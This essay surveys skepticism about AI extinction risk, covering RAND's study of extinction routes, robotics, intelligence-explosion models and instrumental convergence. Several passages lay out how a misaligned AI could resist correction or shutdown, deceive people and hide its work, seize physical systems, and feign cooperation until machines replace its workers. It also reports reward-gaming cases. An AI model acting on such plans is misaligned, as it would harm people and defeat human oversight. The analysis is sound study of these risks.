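# Skepticism about AI Extinction Risk: Plausibility, Opportunity Cost and the Choice to Delegate

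## What the skeptic claims

Skepticism about AI extinction risk is the view that artificial intelligence is too unlikely to kill everyone for that risk to be one of the world's chief concerns. Some skeptics think AI already does grave harm, while others expect it to do enormous good, but they all reject the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, issued on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to class that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

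The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still a major scientific advance away. The headlines surprised Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who had signed the statement. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), on his blog Schneier on Security, he explained that he does not think AI threatens extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI is a danger of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, read "global priority" more strictly, as one of a society's highest priorities. Someone could accept the statement on Schneier's reading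 and reject it on theirs without changing any belief about AI.

Both groups of critics also doubted that the signatories were sincere. Richards and colleagues asked why anyone who found the danger plausible would not stop all AI research, and Lazar and colleagues put a similar question to anyone who feared existing systems or their immediate successors. The inference that people who don't call for a halt must be insincere looks weaker now. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, posting that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The newsletter *AISN 65* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has gathered more than 50,000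 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain. Some people who believe in the danger therefore do call for drastic action while others keep working on AI, though their sincerity is not evidence that they are right.

### Extinction, misuse and misalignment

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control, even if people survive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides switch between such terms. Bengio has used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less as synonyms, and Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves from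 lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without noting the change.

Some skeptical arguments apply only to extinction, not to other AI catastrophes. For example, killing the last few thousand people, on remote islands or in submarines, is much harder than killing most people. That is a reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but it is not a reason to doubt that AI could leave a hundred million survivors living under machines they cannot switch off.

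It also matters how AI would cause a disaster. Someone might misuse it deliberately to cause harm, or people might rely on a system that fails by accident. As an example of misuse, Swoboda and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers repurposed a drug-design AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Such cases don't require the AI to be very clever or to have goals of its own. In misalignment, by contrast, an AI pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend, and in the extreme case resists their attempts to correct it.

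Most skeptics direct their arguments at misalignment. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, for instance through a fault in an automated nuclear strike system, but they think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to cause them than a highly intelligent one. Lazar and colleagues expect a "rogue human" with AI's help to do damage well before a rogue AI could. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" but still treats AI's dangers as real. These positions are coherent, but their implications are limited, because even a sound argument that machines have no wish to dominate anyone does not address the risk of a terrorist using a capable chatbot.

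### The argument that skeptics reject

The standard argument for extinction risk concerns misaligned AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Swoboda and colleagues summarise its first five steps in roughly this order:

1. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what a powerful AI should aim at. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then his food did.
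2. Whatever its final goal, an AI has reason to keep itself running, gather resources, improve its own abilities and protect its goal from change, since all of these help with nearly any goal. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
3. AI comes to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin, perhaps quickly, once AI systems can improve themselves.
4. People notice that the AI is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down. The AI resists, for the reasons in step 2.
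5. Because it is far better at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses, the AI wins, and people cannot regain control.
6. Everyone dies, either because the AI wants the resources they live on or because they remain an obstacle to its plans.

Loss of control, at step 5, is already an existential catastrophe, but it leaves people alive. Extinction also requires step 6, which needs its own defence. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors, describes one way it could happen. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) quotes the forecast's ending, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

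A skeptic needs to refute only one step of this argument, and different skeptics dispute different ones. Pinker disputes step 3. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument only requires that trend to continue past the human level. Richards and colleagues dispute step 6. They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, metals and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. They concede that this protection would lapse if machines ran the entire supply chain, including mines and shipping, but they think that is a long way off.

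Casting doubt on one step in the argument for extinction risk lowers the probability of extinction but doesn't make it zero. A skeptic who is 95 per cent sure that a step fails still leaves a one-in-twenty chance that it holds, in which case the rest of the argument applies. The skeptic's case therefore needs more than doubts about the scenario.

### The skeptic's four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

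1. Extinction caused by AI is very unlikely.
2. Very unlikely outcomes should not command major resources, however bad they would be.
3. Those resources would do more good elsewhere.
4. The dangerous step, giving AI systems critical powers, is one that people can refuse to take.

Richards and colleagues come closest to holding all four premises. They call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and liken the demand to prepare for it anyway to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of hell makes it prudent to believe in God. They add that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and academics can study only so many dangers, which is why the world spends rather little on deflecting asteroids. They also expect a series of checkpoints on the way to catastrophe at which people could notice the danger and intervene (Swoboda and colleagues give a formal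 version of this argument). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, states premise 4 most bluntly. It says "We could just not" about giving AI control of military decisions generally, and it advises people to deny computers the ability to launch devastating weapons.

Which premises the skeptic needs depends on the conclusion. Premise 1 is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to worry. It does not settle what governments should do, because an unlikely outcome can still do great harm on average. The usual measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the chance of AI killing all eight billion people were one in ten thousand, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. To conclude that the risk is not a priority, the skeptic therefore also needs premise 2 or premise 3.

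Premise 2 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, we should ignore any outcome below some probability, however terrible it is. On the weak reading, we should weigh the outcome in proportion to its probability, and its priority then depends on what else the money could buy, which is the subject of premise 3. Richards and colleagues object to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, since any probability above zero would then make it outweigh every lesser problem. That objection seems fair against calculations that use infinities, but the figure of 800,000 deaths doesn't, so a skeptic needs another reason to dismiss it.

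Premise 3 can be true even if premise 1 is false. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but knows of no measure that would reduce it may sensibly prefer to buy malaria nets. Premise 3 can also be false when premise 1 is true, if some way of lowering the risk is cheap or worth having anyway. Prominent skeptics are milder on this point than their titles suggest. Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk should not stop. They favour work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour, because it brings benefits soon, and they object only to ranking extinction by AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) likewise calls superintelligence remote but supports continued research on misalignment. These skeptics dispute how high the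 risk should rank, and they can do so without the strong reading of premise 2.

Premise 4 is partly a reason for premise 1. It concerns delegation, which means giving an AI system authority to decide or act without a person approving each step. A crude way to see the connection is to split the probability into factors:

P(extinction) = P(a capable, misaligned AI exists) × P(it gains critical powers, if it exists) × P(it kills everyone, if it has them)

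Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, which gives a product of 0.001. The second factor is low because the skeptic is confident that people will refuse to hand over control. If it were 0.8, the product would be 0.016, sixteen times as high. A skeptic who calls extinction improbable on these grounds and then adds that people can refuse anyway is counting the same consideration twice.

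Premise 4 is about what people can refuse, but the middle factor depends on what they will refuse, and pressure from commercial and military rivals discourages refusal. An AI could also gain powers that nobody gave it. EFF itself lists breaches of computer security and the impersonation of people among the dangers, and it asks for safeguards against simulated launch orders. Such safeguards are a form of mitigation, and people have to design, fund and maintain them, so premise 4 requires some of the same resources that would go elsewhere under premise 3.

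### Who the skeptics are

Some skeptics mainly doubt that AI will become capable enough to cause extinction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from ordinary AI to superintelligence. Brookings went further in July 2025, arguing that large language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023 and that general intelligence was not close. Later progress has undermined the claim of a slowdown. As Alexander points out, by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

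Someone can give up that claim and remain a skeptic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. But he says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile motive and superintelligence together would lead to the death of every human. He doubts step 6, for which better scores in mathematics are much weaker evidence.

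The public argument seems to be mostly about premise 1. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. Where an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only 11 per cent concerned values. The optimists' main reasons were that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, and that designed machines lack the drives evolution gave to animals. But a podcast host is perhaps more likely to ask whether AI is dangerous than how to divide a budget, so premises 2 and 3 may have had less chance to come up.

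Other skeptics put present harms first, and they can make their case largely without premise 1. Lazar and colleagues grant that the advances of 2023 may have raised the probability of a rogue AI wiping out humanity. But they object to prioritizing that risk, because AI is already doing harm and threatens to deepen inequality and erode freedom, and people can act on those problems without waiting for an unpredictable breakthrough. Many of these skeptics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from such work, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. Marcus suspects that every warning of doom also brings the leading AI companies more investment, and therefore more power.

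Other skeptics put AI's benefits first. Koçak and colleagues describe "techno-optimists" who see AI as an extraordinary chance to improve human life. ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), from an American technology think tank, shares some of that optimism and plays down several nearer-term harms. It argues that nations can choose not to become surveillance states, that technology firms' market power tends not to last, and that tools to detect deepfakes are on the way. For these skeptics, the opportunity cost of caution, meaning the value of the best alternative given up, is largely the cures and growth that AI might have brought sooner.

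The two camps therefore specify premise 3 in conflicting ways. Lazar and colleagues want new institutions to restrain AI and the people who profit from it, and they ask whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for building godlike systems at all. A benefits-first skeptic wants the same systems sooner. Even if both camps persuaded a legislator that extinction deserves no special priority, the legislator would not know whether to speed up AI or restrain it.

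## Whether an AI could kill every human

Killing every human is a physical task, so one can assess how hard it would be without asking whether any AI would want to do it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, asked only whether an AI could succeed. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, which excluded a war or plague that ended civilisation but left survivors.

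Michael Vermeer and his colleagues hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. The team tried to refute the hypothesis by examining whether an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or chemicals that heat the planet.

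### Weapons, disease and heat

Nuclear weapons were the weakest candidate for killing every human. The team considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI breaking into the launch systems itself. But even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. In the most pessimistic modelling reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), smoke from a war between Russia and the United States blocks the sun, crops fail, and more than five billion people die. That would still leave around three billion alive, and another team of modellers expects much less soot.

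Disease is harder to dismiss as a means of extinction. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. But in a world of about 8.2 billion people, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent would still leave about 820,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

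This arithmetic is slightly too optimistic. If chance alone decided who lived, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never meet another. Communities that had isolated themselves before the disease arrived would have a much better chance, and the team saw them as the main obstacle to extinction because the AI would have to reach them and kill them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that a second weapon could make up for a less lethal disease, and that a small group of survivors might die out in the next natural disaster. They could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

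The third case, deliberate warming of the climate, challenged the hypothesis most. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could retreat towards the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases that persist for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. It did not declare the hypothesis falsified because it was unclear what AI would contribute. A human group with enough factories and secrecy could attempt the same thing.

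So the researchers could not confirm their hypothesis, because they could answer with a clear no only in the nuclear case. Even a clear no in all three cases would not have been enough, since the hypothesis covers every possible scenario, including methods that nobody at RAND thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, complains that the researchers tried to predict the plans of something far smarter than themselves. That seems right, though nobody can assess a method that nobody can name, and the same complaint would apply to any reassurance.

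The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis too hard to refute. A scenario with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would not conclusively be an extinction threat, so it would not refute the hypothesis, yet any government would want to know about it. The study does support a weaker claim, that killing everyone in a single campaign would be extremely hard. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose survey also covers asteroids, volcanoes and physics experiments, reaches much the same view, calling total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination.

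### What an AI would need

From the three cases, the RAND team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

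The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. Vermeer thinks AI's benefits are too valuable to give up over such an uncertain danger, but finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Nobody seems to have done so yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report judged that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

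The goal of killing everyone could come from a person. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and hoped to wipe out everyone except its several thousand members. Two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards biological weapons. That makes mass murder easier, but extinction requires more. Even if Aum Shinrikyo had succeeded, its surviving members would have numbered about as many as Vermeer thinks the species needs.

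An AI may not need the objective of killing everyone in order to do it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and kills everyone because it is indifferent to their survival. Richards and colleagues provide a good precedent, although they used it to argue against the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, and three-quarters of all species died out, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example does show that superior intelligence is not what decides such events. But it also counts against RAND's claim that extinction requires an actor who seeks it, because the plants were not trying to kill anything.

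RAND's team argues that nobody could accidentally release enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone, because people would notice and intervene. Whoever did it would have to act deliberately and conceal the work. This argument holds only as long as people are able to intervene, so an AI that had already escaped human control would not need to conceal what it was doing.

Richards and colleagues also argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". In their view, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply the resources it uses. This is true of present systems, but it depends on people running the power stations, and that can change.

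### Whether an AI would keep people alive

The skeptic has a stronger case on the requirement that an AI keep operating without people. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need people to keep it running. The RAND team agrees that AI needs people for now. It wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", so an AI that unleashed a plague in 2026 would in effect shut itself down too.

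However, this restrains only an AI that cares whether it keeps running. Some skeptics deny that machines would have any drive to survive, so they cannot rely on that drive to protect people. The prospect of a later power failure would not deter an AI whose goal did not extend past next month. Nor would it deter a defective system that misjudged the consequences.

Dependence also protects only as many people as the AI needs. Suppose 50 million workers could keep the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories going. Dependence would then give the AI no reason to spare the other 99.4 per cent of humanity. The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend, because people depend on plants but still clear forests and have driven many plant species extinct.

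Still, the need for even a small human workforce makes some attacks much harder. A plague would kill electrical engineers along with everyone else, so an AI that released one would have to protect its workers from the disease and later kill them some other way. This is a reason to think extinction is unlikely while AI depends on human workers. It gives little reason to think existential catastrophe in the wider sense is unlikely, since an AI that kept people as a workforce would already have taken control from them.

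Richards and colleagues concede that the protection lapses once machines can do all the work. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have good reason to behave well until then, so we could not infer from a long record of cooperation what it would do afterwards. It wouldn't need to plan the automation, because companies already have commercial reasons to automate whatever they can. How far they get depends largely on robots.

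### Robots at the end of 2026

In 2023 Richards and colleagues wrote that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI and was unlikely to catch up. They reasoned that AI's progress is tied to the digital world, where copying is nearly instantaneous and computing power grows exponentially.

Humanoid robots are still very limited. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* reported from a robotics conference in Boston that people were steering many humanoids by remote control, while other humanoids could do only one narrow task. Humanoids were working at Hyundai and BMW sites, but only in trials.

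Google DeepMind announced a more impressive trial on 10 November 2026, along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movement. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running the model worked on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96 per cent success. Errors add up over a longer job, however. If a job had twenty steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, and any mistake ruined the job, the robot would complete it only 44 per cent of the time. A robot can sometimes fix its own mistakes, and this one did correct gaps in the trays.

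General-purpose language models are worse at handling objects. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, had nine such models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the persistent problem, and models that lifted a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms.

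Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out that the best demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most, whereas rebuilding a car engine takes hours. It predicts that solving the remaining problems will take many years, perhaps decades. That may be right, but a similar recent forecast was badly wrong. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, such as buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. One company completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. However, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in deployment.

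Richards and colleagues' reason for expecting slow progress in robotics has held up less well than the forecast itself, because progress in software now carries over to robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page advertises that developers can adapt the model to any two-armed robot in a few hours. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, briefly topped a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised robotics models, though Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it paused for seconds at a time between movements, which is far too slow for most work. DeepMind also used one of its language models to generate thousands of simulations from a single real scene and to help investigate why robots were failing at tasks. If AI can speed up robotics research in this way, the past pace of robotics is a poor guide to its future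 pace.

But even a good humanoid robot would be a long way from an automated economy. Richards and colleagues say machines would have to take over mining, shipping, the trade in metals, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and all the logistics that connect them. Much of manufacturing is already automatic, but The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that the robots that do it are usually fixed in place and repeat one task. The missing part seems to be machines that can repair other machines when something unexpected goes wrong, and a robot that cannot reliably pick up a plate is not close to doing that. AI therefore depends on people today and probably will for some years, but it is much less clear that it will for "the foreseeable future", as Richards and colleagues expected in 2023.

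### If the AI could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that RAND set the wrong test, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. On this view, an AI would only need to show enough force to end resistance, and once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

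If so, the study's most reassuring findings are much less reassuring. Remote communities could survive a sudden attack, but not a search that went on for centuries. An AI could make people run the power stations until it had robots to replace them, so its dependence on people would only delay extinction.

The reply assumes, though, that the AI's control would be worldwide and permanent. Germany's control in the Dutch example was neither, since other countries fought on after the Netherlands surrendered, and their victory ended the occupation after five years. An AI that controlled only some countries, or that had rival AIs, could not count on unlimited time. Germany also had soldiers to send in after the bombing. An AI would need either robots, with the limitations just described, or a great many people willing to enforce its orders.

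The Observatory adds "if desired", and the AI would still need some reason to kill everyone. People who had permanently lost the power to resist would not be much of an obstacle to its plans. An AI with a weak hold on power would have more reason to kill everyone, but less time to do it. If its hold were secure, people might die only as a by-product, for example because it had covered their farmland with power plants. We can learn little about that possibility from RAND's three cases, since in all of them the AI tries to cause extinction while people can still stop it.

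## Whether an AI would become powerful enough, and would try

Today's AI systems cannot take control from people, so the argument for extinction risk depends on AI becoming much more capable and on some AI then using its abilities against people. Skeptics dispute both steps on theoretical grounds. They argue that each increase in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last, and that an AI could have a use for power without being willing to seize it.

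### Runaway self-improvement

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was as far above people's as people's is above that of mice.

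Bostrom's version of the explosion shows how much growth the idea requires. He divides the design effort going into AI, which he calls optimization power, by the effort that each unit of improvement requires, which he calls recalcitrance. If an AI does its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives:

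growth in I per month ∝ I ÷ (1/I) = I²

This growth is faster than exponential because it reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance rests on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which he attributed to roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since economists estimate that a doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

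This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI could multiply the number of researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) grows about tenfold a year. If AI researchers were as good as human ones, a little over a year of such growth would be enough to run eighteen times as many of them. But part of that growth comes from buying more chips, and the paper leaves open whether AI research is already slowing down.

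Writers on both sides use the same economic evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites, as a reason for doubt, an estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) builds the same economists' estimate of diminishing returns into its model and still gets more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. It gets this result because it assumes that the number of AIs doing research will grow very rapidly. So the question is whether the supply of researchers will grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

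Suppose AI systems did all the research. If doubling the total research done so far made them more than twice as productive, say 2.5 times, the next doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would accelerate. If it made them only 1.5 times as productive, the next doubling would take longer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates where AI stands relative to this threshold. It models whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. For that to happen, capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, must grow rapidly, because otherwise the tasks left to people would hold up everything else. Efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip, must also grow rapidly, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

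Capability seems to be growing fast enough, but efficiency is a close call. On the central estimate, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, but the true figure could be well below or well above the threshold. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

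According to Thorstad, it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. That looks too strong, because Tadepalli's model includes diminishing returns and still leaves the question open. But the model also assumes that present rates of return persist however advanced AI becomes, the kind of assumption Thorstad distrusts. He cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated accelerating population growth to an infinite world population by 2026.

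### Bottlenecks and the value of more computation

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components become instantaneous and the rest don't speed up at all, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Tadepalli's model has a more general formula for research in which people still have to do some of the tasks:

maximum output = output of the human researchers alone ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

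Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and automating 90 per cent of tasks raises output at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the maximum rises to about 370-fold, though reaching it would take unlimited computing power. Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83.

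Experiments are another possible bottleneck, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent researcher chooses better experiments but cannot make each one run faster. In Luuk's simulations, a searcher that always picked the best available hypothesis took 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The simulated searcher ran one test at a time, whereas many AI researchers could run many tests at once. Still, the result is a reason to expect slower progress in biology or manufacturing than in software. Luuk accepts that delays matter much less in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though testing an idea on a large model uses many chips.

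Thorstad's remaining objection is that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has since supplied a candidate called the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. According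 to Tadepalli, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Critics can fairly doubt that the length of a software task measures general intelligence, but skill at long software tasks is a large part of what an AI would need to improve AI.

### What AI in late 2026 shows

Some skeptics rely on the historical record instead. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that sixty years had produced no instance of sustained self-improvement. He also wrote that annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. METR's measure has no such ceiling, and it has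 risen faster since 2023 than over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI companies report that their models speed up their own research.

None of this progress is runaway self-improvement, however. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, with the rest coming from additional computing power, which people had to finance and build. An explosion driven by software would have to continue without more computing power. Nobody has held computing power fixed to test whether it would, so AI's progress so far does not show whether it would sustain itself.

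The argument for extinction risk may not need an intelligence explosion, since steady progress could also take AI past the human level. Thorstad accepts that some arguments for existential risk rely on steady progress, but thinks they have more to prove. Slow progress gives rival AIs time to emerge and people time to respond, so it becomes harder to explain how any one AI would come to dominate. An AI with less extraordinary abilities would also find it harder to kill everyone, for the physical reasons that RAND's researchers identified. These seem good reasons to think slow progress is safer than an explosion, but they don't show that AI will remain too weak to be dangerous.

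### What instrumental convergence would have to show

A powerful AI would still need a reason to act against people. The usual answer is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
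- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future.

Thorstad does not contest Goal Realization, but he denies that the other two claims follow from it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He accepts that most people pursue money and power to some degree, but very few want to rule the world. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires agents that care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

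A misaligned AI would not necessarily try to cause human extinction. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be harmless. Those who expect worse point to cases in which training went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it on the grounds that the aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

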